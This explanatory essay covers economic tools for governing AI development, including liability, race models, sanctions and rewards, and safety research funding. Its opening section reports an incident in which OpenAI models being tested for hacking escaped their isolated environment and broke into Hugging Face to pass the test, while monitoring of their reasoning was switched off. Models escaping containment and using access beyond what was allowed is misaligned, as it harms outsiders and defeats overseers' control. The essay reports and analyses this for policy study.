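# Incentives, restrictions and liability as tools for governing AI development

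## Why might AI developers take more risk than society wants?

AI governance is how governments, courts and companies steer the building and release of AI systems. Much of the debate is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Within the rules that apply, a frontier developer decides how much to spend on safety and how long to test a model, but people outside the company bear some of the consequences.

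### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, without some of the safeguards that its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this; they were looking for ways to pass the test. About 700 AI agents (copies of a model, each working through a task on its own) took part in the attack, according to an analysis by the research firms METR and Redwood Research, reported in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

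Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the attacker had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, staff realised that OpenAI's own models were responsible. The company went public the next day. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) quotes people as saying that by the time OpenAI noticed anything, Hugging Face had long since contained the threat and the FBI knew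 about it.

Hugging Face, the victim of the hack, bore the first costs. Its staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. Instead of going to court, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of what the models had done and for computing power to build defences, TechSpot reported. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* valued the request at $100 million. A public interest law group did sue OpenAI in September, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The models had also got into accounts on four other online services, which OpenAI (2026) did not name.

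The incident also hurt OpenAI, whose models did the damage. The company spent 3 million hours of chip time on the investigation, delayed frontier research, and had a reputation to protect ahead of a planned share listing. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) values the chip time at between $4 million and $15 million, but cautions that OpenAI may simply have moved computing power over from its research budget. These losses have no particular connection to the size of the harm. If the agents had broken into a hospital, the chip time for the investigation might have cost about the same.

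OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm at signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run that software on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the version it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though that version may have benefited from hindsight. An internal team had also noticed related misbehaviour in late May, but the people who handled a security problem in early July did not learn of its significance. None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI weighed the cost of monitoring against the harm to strangers and decided against it. Ordinary disorganisation explains the gap at least as well, but incentives still matter because they influence how much a company spends on preventing disorganisation.

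### Three separate problems

In *The limits of liability*, the legal scholar Weil (2024) distinguishes three easily confused reasons why a well-run company could take less care than the public would like: a risk externality, a public good problem and a possible race.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. Weil claims that AI developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable models, while third parties who have no say carry most of the risk. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Porcaro (2026) makes the same complaint about the incident in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, where he writes of AI companies "socializing their costs". Benefits can also fall on third parties. If a new model helps people who never pay for it, for instance through cheaper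 medicines, a developer that looks only at its own revenue might release too little. This is a fair point about whether to release a model, but a much weaker argument against a precaution that lowers the risk without changing the benefits.

Markets also supply too little safety research because it is a public good, meaning that many can use it without paying. Two companies can use the same safety technique without using it up, and once the idea is out, its inventor can do little to keep it from others. The aftermath of the July incident shows this spillover. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, METR and Redwood Research published another 91 pages, and every rival could read both for free. Even before that, the news had led Anthropic to search its own records, where, Forlini reported, it found three unrelated cases of its models doing the same kind of thing. OpenAI could not charge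 Anthropic for prompting that search. Companies still publish safety work, for reputation or out of conviction, so we should expect too little research rather than none. Plenty of safety spending is not a public good, however, such as guards on one company's servers, which protect only against that company's accidents.

Developers may also take risks to keep up with competitors, since caution takes time and a slower developer may lose customers, staff or investors to a faster one. OpenAI said in its first statement that the new controls it put in place after the breach came "at the cost of research velocity". How long a leading developer can delay depends on how close its competitors are. Many people in the industry think open models, which anyone can download, are three to six months behind the frontier, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo,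 2026). On that estimate, a leader that paused for half a year would be competing with free models as good as its own. Some in the technology industry have the same worry about countries, and argue that controls would only hamper American firms while Chinese companies give away ever stronger models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Weil writes that race dynamics "may" exist beyond the other two problems, and some tentativeness seems right. Companies also say they are racing when they want to avoid rules. And OpenAI did slow down after July and paused some training, so the pressure to keep going is not absolute. But it slowed down only after its models had broken into another company, even though its own staff had seen early signs in May.

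### Acting before harm and after it

The tools for dealing with these problems apply either before any harm occurs (ex ante) or after it (ex post). Ex post tools can also prevent harm, because a developer that expects to pay later has a reason to be careful now.

Governments can fund safety research, tax developers according to the risk they create, require approval before a model goes into use, or limit how fast companies develop more capable models. These are ex ante tools, which apply before harm occurs. The main ex post tool, which applies afterward, is liability, where courts make a developer pay for the harm it causes. Regulators can also fine a company for breaking a rule, even if no one was harmed. Fines can work either way, since a regulator may discover the violation before an accident or because of one.

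The July incident shows a weakness in both approaches. An ex post tool depends on identifying who caused the harm. For five days after announcing the attack, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, and it found out because OpenAI traced the activity and disclosed its role. A developer that expects nobody to trace an accident back to it has little reason to fear damages. An ex ante tool depends on someone anticipating the danger. OpenAI had tested and approved the isolated environment before the models found previously unknown flaws in it, and an outside inspector in June might well have approved it too. However, the inspector could have asked why the monitoring was off without foreseeing any particular flaw.

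### An invented developer

A worked example makes the tools easier to compare. Its numbers are all invented, and nobody can currently calculate such figures for a real model with any confidence.

Suppose a frontier developer would earn $1 billion by releasing a finished model now, but the release has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm to other people. A safety measure that costs $200 million would cut that chance to 0.2%.

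Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Without the measure it is

$$0.01 \times \$50\text{ billion} = \$500\text{ million},$$

and with the measure it is

$$0.002 \times \$50\text{ billion} = \$100\text{ million}.$$

The measure therefore prevents $400 million of expected harm at a cost of $200 million, which leaves society $200 million better off. But if the developer bears none of the harm, it would spend $200 million and gain nothing, so it skips the measure.

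| Choice | Developer's gain | Expected harm to others | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Release without the measure | $1,000 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Release with the measure | $800 million | $100 million | $700 million |

The table counts the developer's earnings as the only benefit of the release. Adding benefits to users would raise both of the lower rows by the same amount, so the case for the measure would not change. In this example, society wants the model released with the measure, but the developer prefers to release it without. With other numbers, the best choice for society could be no release. If the chance of disaster were 3% and no measure could reduce it, the expected harm would be $1.5 billion, more than the $1 billion in earnings.

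A developer may have enough reason to buy the measure even if it expects to bear only part of the harm. If it expects to bear a share $s$ of any harm, the measure saves it $s \times \$400$ million, which exceeds the price of $200 million if $s$ is above one half. A more expensive measure would require a larger share. At a price of $390 million, the measure would still be worth buying for society, but a developer that expected to bear 90% of the harm would save only $360 million and would turn it down.

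Expected harm is an average over many releases, and a developer that skips the measure will get away with it 99 times out of 100. Taking the measure on 125 such releases would cost $25 billion and prevent, on average, one $50 billion disaster. That is worth the money, but a company or regulator watching only a handful of releases couldn't tell from the results whether the measure works. Using expected harm also treats a 1% chance of losing $50 billion as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $500 million. Anyone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is worse than that will want more care than this calculation justifies.

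So far the example includes only the externality. Small changes add the other two problems and show that making the developer pay for the harm it causes does not solve them.

Safety research can be a public good, since it can reduce risk at companies that did not pay for it. Suppose a $600 million research project would achieve the same reduction in risk as the $200 million measure, but at four companies with similar models, including the developer. The project would prevent $400 million of expected harm at each company, or $1.6 billion in total, far more than it costs. But even a developer that paid for all of its own harm would save only $400 million by spending $600 million, so each company would wait for another to do the research.

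A race with rivals can lead a developer to skip the original measure even if it bears all of the harm it causes. Suppose the measure takes some months to put in place, and in that time a rival releases first and takes $300 million of the developer's sales. The measure would now save the developer $400 million but cost it $500 million, including the lost sales, so the developer skips it. Society still wants the developer to take the measure, because the $300 million only moves from one company to another, at least if releasing first doesn't make the rival's model more dangerous. If both companies took the measure and released at the same time, neither would lose sales to the other, but each would have a reason to release early.

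## What does a model of an AI race predict about rewards and sanctions?

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) studies races like the one in the last example, but in a population of developers that copy each other's successes. It gives exact conditions under which developers cut corners, then adds the option for careful developers to punish or reward their rivals. The model uses no data from real companies, but it shows which assumptions determine whether a sanction or a reward works better.

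### The race

Two developers compete for a prize $B$, the large profit from being first to dominate some market with AI. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions (safe) or ignores them (unsafe). Safe development moves at speed 1 and takes $W$ rounds, while unsafe development moves at a higher speed $s$ and takes $W/s$ rounds. If $W$ is 100 and $s$ is 1.5, an unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds instead of 100. The developer that finishes first takes the whole prize, and developers that finish together split it.

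Unsafe development can end in a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has earned. The probability of this is $p_r$ for a developer that ignores precautions in every round. Its rival loses nothing in the disaster, and the model does not include the public.

Developers also earn a small market income each round, and precautions cost them a little, but the prize is so large that these amounts hardly affect the results. In the main calculations, the prize is 10,000, the market income is 4 a round and precautions cost 1 a round.

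The model scores a strategy by its average earnings per round. With those numbers and a disaster risk of 0.5, and leaving out the small amounts, the earnings are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 75 | 37.5 |

Two safe developers split a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds, so each earns 50 a round. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and would each earn 75 a round, but the risk of disaster halves that to 37.5. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round, which the risk halves to 75. Each developer therefore earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

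Developers in this model do not work any of this out. They imitate. In a population of 100, a developer A now and then looks at another developer B and copies its strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}},$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are their earnings and $\beta$ sets how much earnings matter. If both earn the same, the chance is one half, and it rises as B pulls ahead. Very occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

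In a large population, one strategy spreads more easily than the other if it earns more against an even mix of both. In the table, safe development earns a total of 50 against the two kinds of rival and unsafe development earns 112.5, so unsafe development takes over.

### Three zones of risk

The same comparison works for any level of risk. Developers as a group are better off if all of them are safe when a safe pair earns more than an unsafe pair:

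$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\frac{sB}{2W}, \quad\text{which means}\quad p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s}.$$

But safe development spreads only if it earns more against an even mix. A safe developer gets half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets a whole prize against a safe rival and half of one against an unsafe rival, which makes three halves. So safe development spreads when

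$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\frac{3sB}{2W}, \quad\text{which means}\quad p_r > 1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

At $s = 1.5$ the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. They divide the possible levels of risk into what the paper calls an innovation zone, a dilemma zone and a compliance zone.

When the risk from unsafe development is below 0.33, in the innovation zone, developers ignore precautions and are better off as a group for doing so, because the extra speed outweighs the risk. Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, unsafe development fails so often that developers give it up without outside pressure. Developers end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them only between the two thresholds, so the model gives a reason to intervene only there.

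The dilemma zone contains two situations. Up to a risk of $1 - 1/(2s)$, or 0.67, a developer gains by cutting corners against a safe rival, as in the table. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer would stay safe if it could count on its rival to do the same. Unsafe development spreads in this range only because a safe developer gets nothing if its rival is unsafe.

### Adding sanctions and rewards

Han and colleagues then add two kinds of developer that are always safe. After a rival has been unsafe, a sanctioner slows that rival down by $s_\beta$ and loses $s_\alpha$ of its own speed. Reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press might have this effect, as might refusing to collaborate. A rewarder speeds up a safe rival by $s_\beta$, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, and also loses $s_\alpha$ of its own speed.

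The incentives act on speed because speed decides who wins the prize. The results also held in a version of the model where unsafe developers sometimes lose a whole round's earnings after being caught. Losing a few rounds' income matters little to a company about to win a much larger prize.

Suppose first that a sanction slows both sides equally. The unsafe developer runs the first round at full speed and the rest at $s - s_\alpha$, so it finishes after

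$$r = 1+\frac{W-s}{s-s_\alpha} = \frac{W-s_\alpha}{s-s_\alpha}$$

rounds. It still wins, since its rival has slowed down just as much, but it now earns only $(1-p_r)B/r$ a round. Two sanctioners have no reason to punish each other and earn $B/2W$ each. Sanctioners therefore spread at the expense of unsafe developers when

$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W}+\frac{B}{r}\right), \quad\text{which means}\quad p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s+2W/r}.$$

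For $s = 1.5$ and $W = 100$, stronger sanctions lower the threshold as follows:

| Speed that each side loses | Sanctioner's speed | Unsafe rival's speed | Rounds until the rival wins | Sanctioners spread if risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 132 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 395 | 0.50 |
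| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | never | 0.33 |

A negative speed means that the developer loses ground it had already gained. To cover the whole dilemma zone, the sanction has to stop the unsafe developer completely, and the sanctioner ruins its own project in the process. This strategy can still spread because a safe developer facing an unsafe rival was going to lose the race anyway, so it gives up very little by slowing down. Sanctions can therefore work in the model even when they hurt the sender as much as the target.

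Rewards work differently. Two rewarders speed each other up and move at $1 + s_\beta - s_\alpha$, while a rewarder that meets an unsafe rival still gets nothing. Putting that speed into the earlier condition gives

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1+s_\beta-s_\alpha}{3s}.$$

If giving a reward slows the giver by 0.5 and receiving one adds 1 to the receiver's speed, two developers who reward each other both move at 1.5, as fast as unsafe developers but without the risk. The threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.67, as it does with a sanction of 0.75. A reward helps only if the receiver gains more speed than the giver loses, so the model assumes that cooperation produces extra progress. This assumption seems more plausible for sharing a technique than for lending engineers.

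Both worked examples remove only a quarter of the dilemma zone, and unsafe development still prevails from 0.33 to 0.67. Even above the new threshold, developers do not all become safe permanently. Once everyone is a sanctioner, there is nobody to punish, so developers that are safe but never punish do equally well. As these become common, unsafe developers can return, until sanctioners drive them out again.

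### Over-regulation

Sanctions that slow both developers equally never lower the threshold below 0.33, so they don't affect the innovation zone. But when a sanction slows its target much more than its sender, sanctioners can drive out unsafe developers even where the risk is low. For example, if it slows the sanctioner by 0.3 and the unsafe developer by 1, the sanctioner moves at 0.7 and its rival at 0.5, so the sanctioner wins the race and takes the prize.

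Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, because sanctions suppress risk-taking that would have left the developers better off as a group. They found no such effect for rewards. Developers that accept rewards without giving any always do better than rewarders, and in the innovation zone unsafe developers then displace those that only accept rewards. Rewards are harmless there partly because they are weak. Rewarders stay rare at every level of risk and mainly help other safe developers spread.

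In the dilemma zone, sanctions usually reduce unsafe development at least as much as rewards do. Rewards do better only when they slow the giver a lot but speed up the receiver much more, for example a speed loss of 1.5 against a gain of 3. When both incentives were available, sanctioners prevailed because they received rewards without giving any, and the results were similar to those with sanctions alone.

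That last result is about rewards that companies give by slowing their own progress. A government that pays for rewards out of taxes does not have to compete with anyone who refuses to contribute, so the result is a weak argument against public support such as research funding.

The paper's advice depends on what a regulator knows. It favours strong sanctions when a technology is clearly high-risk from early on, such as new aircraft, medical products and biotechnology. When the risk is unknown, it treats rewards as the safer choice, because a mistaken reward does less damage to useful innovation than a mistaken sanction. The paper predicts that this uncertainty will be common, since evidence about a new technology's effects often arrives only after many people are using it.

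### Harm to outsiders

This advice relies on an innovation zone in which it is fine to ignore precautions. But "better off as a group" refers only to the developers. If a disaster also harms other people, the zone shrinks by an amount that is easy to calculate.

Suppose that a disaster costs outsiders $h$ times the prize, on top of the prize that the developers lose. Counting everyone's losses, safe development is better when

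$$s\,[1-p_r(1+h)] < 1, \quad\text{which means}\quad p_r > \frac{1-1/s}{1+h}.$$

With no outside harm, this equals the original threshold of 0.33. For the invented developer, with $50 billion of possible harm against earnings of $1 billion, $h$ is 50 and the threshold falls to about 0.0065, or 0.65%. The developer's 1% chance of disaster would put it well inside the innovation zone in the original model, where punishing it would count as over-regulation. When harm to outsiders is included, the developer is in the dilemma zone, which now runs from 0.65% to 78%. The upper end stays at 78% because developers still copy whatever earns the most, and harm to outsiders does not reduce their earnings.

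The case for rewards under uncertainty is much weaker if the innovation zone is this small. If all a regulator knew about the risk was that most of the harm would fall on outsiders, it would have less reason to worry about over-regulation. But if harm to outsiders is only a tenth of the prize, the threshold drops only to 0.30, and the original advice mostly holds.

Leaving outsiders out of the model can be defended. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users, unlike the risks of climate change, which everyone shares. This may be true of a product that fails its customers, but it fits the July incident badly, because Hugging Face, an outsider, was harmed first.

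The innovation zone also depends on how the model accounts for speed. Two unsafe developers each get the same half of the prize as two safe ones, but in a third less time. The model counts this as 1.5 times the earnings, as though a new race started the moment the old one ended. If the prize came only once and nobody minded waiting, two safe developers would always do better than two unsafe ones, and the zone would disappear. The assumption gives stranger results at higher speeds. If unsafe development were three times as fast as safe development, it would have the higher payoff in the model even at a 60% risk of disaster.

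### When a disaster hits every competitor

Other race models assume that a disaster hurts all of the competitors, whoever causes it. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), presents the earliest of these models, in which $n$ teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the probability that the project succeeds. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

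If nobody knows how skilled anyone is, the probability of disaster comes to

$$1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

whenever this is above zero. With $\mu = 1$ and maximum enmity ($e = 1$), two teams face a 50% risk and five teams an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether, because each no longer minds so much if the other wins. The model has no sanctions or rewards, but this suggests another way to change incentives: make losing less painful, for instance through joint projects or shared technology.

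In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information makes the race more dangerous. The risk of disaster rises from 50% when the two teams know nothing about anyone's skill to 67% when they know their own, or everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms keep adjusting their speed as they watch each other, and restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, since it could build up a lead before its rival responds. The results differ mostly because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they cannot punish a rival for cutting corners. Sanctions of the kind that Han and colleagues describe require information, because a developer has to see that its rival has been unsafe.

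Fudenberg and Koh also find three ranges of risk, but their middle range differs from the dilemma zone. They concentrate on outcomes in which firms respond to the current position and not to past behaviour. Among these, only racing is stable at low risk and only restraint is stable at high risk. Both are stable in the middle range, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A change in expectations could therefore be enough to slow the race without any permanent sanction.

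A larger shared disaster does not always make firms more careful, though. In Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when firms deploy, because each firm expects the same loss whether it goes first or second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can lower the risk by pausing, which gives it a reason to hold back. Which model is more realistic depends on whether the world becomes safer when a leader stops, or whether a rival soon does the same dangerous thing.

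Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two pressures: the contest for the prize, and the risk each company imposes on the others. In this model, racing companies face a 75% risk of catastrophe, compared with 4% if a common rule set the same pace for all. Averaged over the two possible orders of removing these pressures, the contest explains 65% of the gap in risk. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the contest explains 44%. The split is only an illustration, because the 75% comes from a published scenario and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that companies would race as fast as that scenario assumes. But it supports the earlier point that making a developer pay for harm addresses only part of the problem.

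The effect of rewards is also less clear in these models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on how many firms are competing. A reward that a company can spend on anything could therefore raise the risk. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a more targeted, voluntary scheme that uses part of developers' profits from the race to pay for faster progress on safety.

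In these models, a disaster harms all the competitors, but the models mostly leave out harm to everyone else. Gan's common rule maximises what the companies get, without counting losses to the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took such losses into account.

### Sanctions from a state, and promises to be safe

In the 2021 race model, only competitors punish unsafe developers. A state, unlike a competitor, does not lose a race by imposing a sanction, so $s_\alpha$ is zero in the model's terms. Over-regulation is most likely under this condition.

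A companion paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), models an institution that slows down unsafe developers directly. Punishing every unsafe developer suppressed risk-taking in the innovation zone as well as the dilemma zone. A milder sanction did less damage in the innovation zone but was less effective in the dilemma zone.

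One proposed solution is to punish only broken promises. Before the race, two developers can agree to develop safely. If one of them then breaks the agreement, an institution or the other developer slows it down. A developer that never agreed is not punished for being unsafe. In the model, developers refuse to agree when the risk is low and mostly develop safely when it is high, so the regulator does not need to know the level of risk in advance. If punishment by the other developer is weak, some developers agree and then develop unsafely.

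Developers in the model have a reason to sign because careful developers act safely only towards others who have signed. They act unsafely towards anyone else, so a company that refuses to sign ends up in a race to the bottom. This threat may work between competitors, but it protects the public poorly, because the public would then face two unsafe developers where there might have been one. The scheme also depends on developers judging the risk by the harm to themselves. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, a developer may refuse to sign when society most needs it to.

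More recent models replace the second developer with other groups. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developers repeatedly and decide how closely to check them, while an outside institution punishes unsafe releases. Strong punishment makes safe development advantageous in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe development persist or even dominate. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) varies a regulator's rewards and punishments together in a model with three groups. When both were low, cooperation collapsed from every starting point, which suggests that a small reward plus a small fine may achieve nothing. When both were high, all three groups ended up cooperating, and they did so faster as the incentives grew stronger. The paper is about misinformation, not races between frontier developers, and it does not show which of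 the two incentives had more effect.

Including users in a model matters because they can punish a careless company by leaving it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticizes most models of AI regulation for omitting users' trust and for concentrating on winner-takes-all races, even though several AI products can coexist. If the winner did not take everything, the factor of three in the threshold $1 - 1/(3s)$ would shrink, because a slower developer would still earn something.

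### People and language models in the race

Evidence on how people behave in such a race is recent. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a version of the race in pairs online. Unsafe development was again 1.5 times as fast as safe development. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The winner's risk of losing everything rose with the share of rounds they had played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

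In the experiment in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), players were about as likely to be unsafe with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%. The paper's evolutionary model, in its main setting, predicts instead that unsafe choices should fall from 98% to 2% between those two levels. The model matched the experiment better under the assumption that players pay little attention to differences in earnings and often try something at random. The experiment's rules also differ from those of the 2021 model, so that model's thresholds do not carry over exactly, but players showed no sign of switching sharply from unsafe to safe as the risk rose.

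People responded more to each other. If the two players were level and a player had just been safe, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would be unsafe in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the patterns do not prove cause and effect. Still, real players seem to copy each other a lot, whereas adding developers who copy their rival's last move made no difference in the 2021 model. If copying does matter, a sanction that stops one developer from cutting corners might also make its rivals more careful.

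Language models are a doubtful substitute for human subjects, though they are cheaper to test. Pham and colleagues ran seven models through the same race and found that the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The human average was 56%. A small older model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the game only 22% of the time. Its choices could also depend on which letter stood for "safe". An earlier paper, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), used language models to simulate regulators, developers and users. Developers and regulators behaved better when users trusted them fully than when users made their trust conditional, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the threat of losing customers keeps companies careful. Since at least one model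 followed a much simpler game poorly, this result may be due more to the prompts than to how regulation works.

Players could not sanction or reward each other in either the experiment with people or Pham and colleagues' simulation. Fernández Domingos and Han list monitoring, liability and a coordinated slowdown among the changes to test next.

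## Does paying for safety research change what developers do?

Governments and charities, unlike the competing developers in the race model, can reward safety without falling behind in a race, and they usually do so by paying for research. Even Weil, who wants liability at the centre of AI governance, makes an exception for safety research. Under liability, a developer pays for the harm its own models cause but earns nothing for making a rival's model safer. Weil suggests rewarding such work through prizes, other public subsidies and philanthropy.

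In the invented example, a research project costs $600 million and prevents $400 million of expected harm at each of four companies. A company that pays for all the harm it causes would need a grant of slightly more than $200 million to make the project worthwhile. A company that pays for only half of the harm would need more than $400 million. In either case, the other three companies benefit only if they learn the results, so the funder would have to require publication. The four companies could also split the cost at $150 million each and all come out ahead, but each would do better still if the other three paid.

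### Ways to pay

Grants pay for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Researchers need no capital of their own, but they win grants by writing convincing proposals, a skill only loosely related to getting results. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

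The institute had promised another round for the summer. It now says on its page for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The first projects are too recent to judge by their results.

ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, gives its programme directors more freedom to move money around. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from 2024 to late 2027, began with the aim of showing that AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees. Ammann, the programme's director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 frontier AI had advanced faster than the plan assumed. ARIA therefore moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for checking mathematically that software and other systems behave as intended. It now offers teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build secure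 software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

A tax credit refunds part of what a company spends on research and lets the company choose the projects. The government doesn't have to judge which projects will succeed, but a company has little reason to choose research that mainly helps its rivals, and it can keep the results secret. The existing US research credit does not distinguish safety research from other research. A credit for safety alone would need a definition of safety research that tax inspectors could apply, and companies would have an incentive to relabel ordinary product work as safety research. A credit also does little for a company without taxable profits unless the government pays it out in cash.

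Prizes pay only for success, so the funder doesn't have to guess who will succeed. But the funder does have to define success in advance, and competitors will aim to meet that definition even if it misses what matters. Prizes can also be expensive. A team with one chance in four of winning and nothing else to gain will enter only if the prize is worth more than four times its costs, which for the $600 million project means more than $2.4 billion. Four such teams would also spend $2.4 billion between them, more than the $1.6 billion of harm that a solution would prevent. Prizes therefore suit problems that are cheap to attempt.

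Money may not be the main attraction of prizes, however. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) studied a century of competitions run by the Royal Agricultural Society of England. Prizes attracted many more competitors and improved the quality of patents, and medals mattered more than cash. The UK government's AI plans of October 2026 include a £15 million challenge prize, but *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (EconoTimes, 2026) does not count it among the security programmes.

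In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set price for a product that does not exist yet. A government could promise, for example, to buy monitoring software for its own departments if the software catches a stated share of test attacks. This rewards a product that is good enough to use, whereas a prize can go to a prototype that nobody wants. The commitment works less well for ideas, such as a published training method, because any developer can copy them and there are no sales for the government to guarantee. The venture capital that the Alignment Project offers alongside its grants has the same limitation, since investors want something they can sell.

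Researchers also need computing power, which AI companies can provide cheaply if they have spare capacity. DIGIT reported that the Alignment Project offers up to £5 million in cloud credits. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory that uses AI against biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Credits encourage large experiments that a university could not afford, but they don't cover salaries, and they make researchers depend on companies whose products they may want to criticise. Governments could instead require developers to reserve computing power for safety work, but that would be a restriction rather than a subsidy.

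A state research institute hires its own scientists and can do work that earns nothing and would never win a prize, such as testing each new model as it comes out. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, and the Treasury announced another £120 million for it in October 2026. Managers and ministers decide what work such an institute rewards, so a change of government can redirect it quickly.

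The United States has relied more on ordinary science funding. In 2023 the National Science Foundation offered $20 million, some of it from philanthropy, for research on safe machine-learning systems. The White House called for more alignment funding in July 2025, a week before the British programme began, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted.

### How the sums compare

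Private donors now fund safety research on a similar scale to governments. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, planned to spend about $40 million on a call for technical research that closed in April 2025. It has since promised up to $160 million to a single nonprofit, Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well the organisation recruits and how much computing power it needs. The decision took six weeks from the first conversation.

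The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger funder. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and share rights at the end of 2025 but gave away only about $41 million that year. It has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That total covers all its causes, and AI model safety is only one of the four areas in the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI*.

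AI companies also fund safety research directly. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, saying in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. The sum is about what the chip time for the Hugging Face investigation may have cost. In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion for cyberdefence. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, describes this as tools, training and technical help for essential services. Such help may protect outsiders from attacks without producing much research on how to control AI.

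The main programmes with known amounts are:

| Programme | Amount | Timing or conditions |
|---|---|---|
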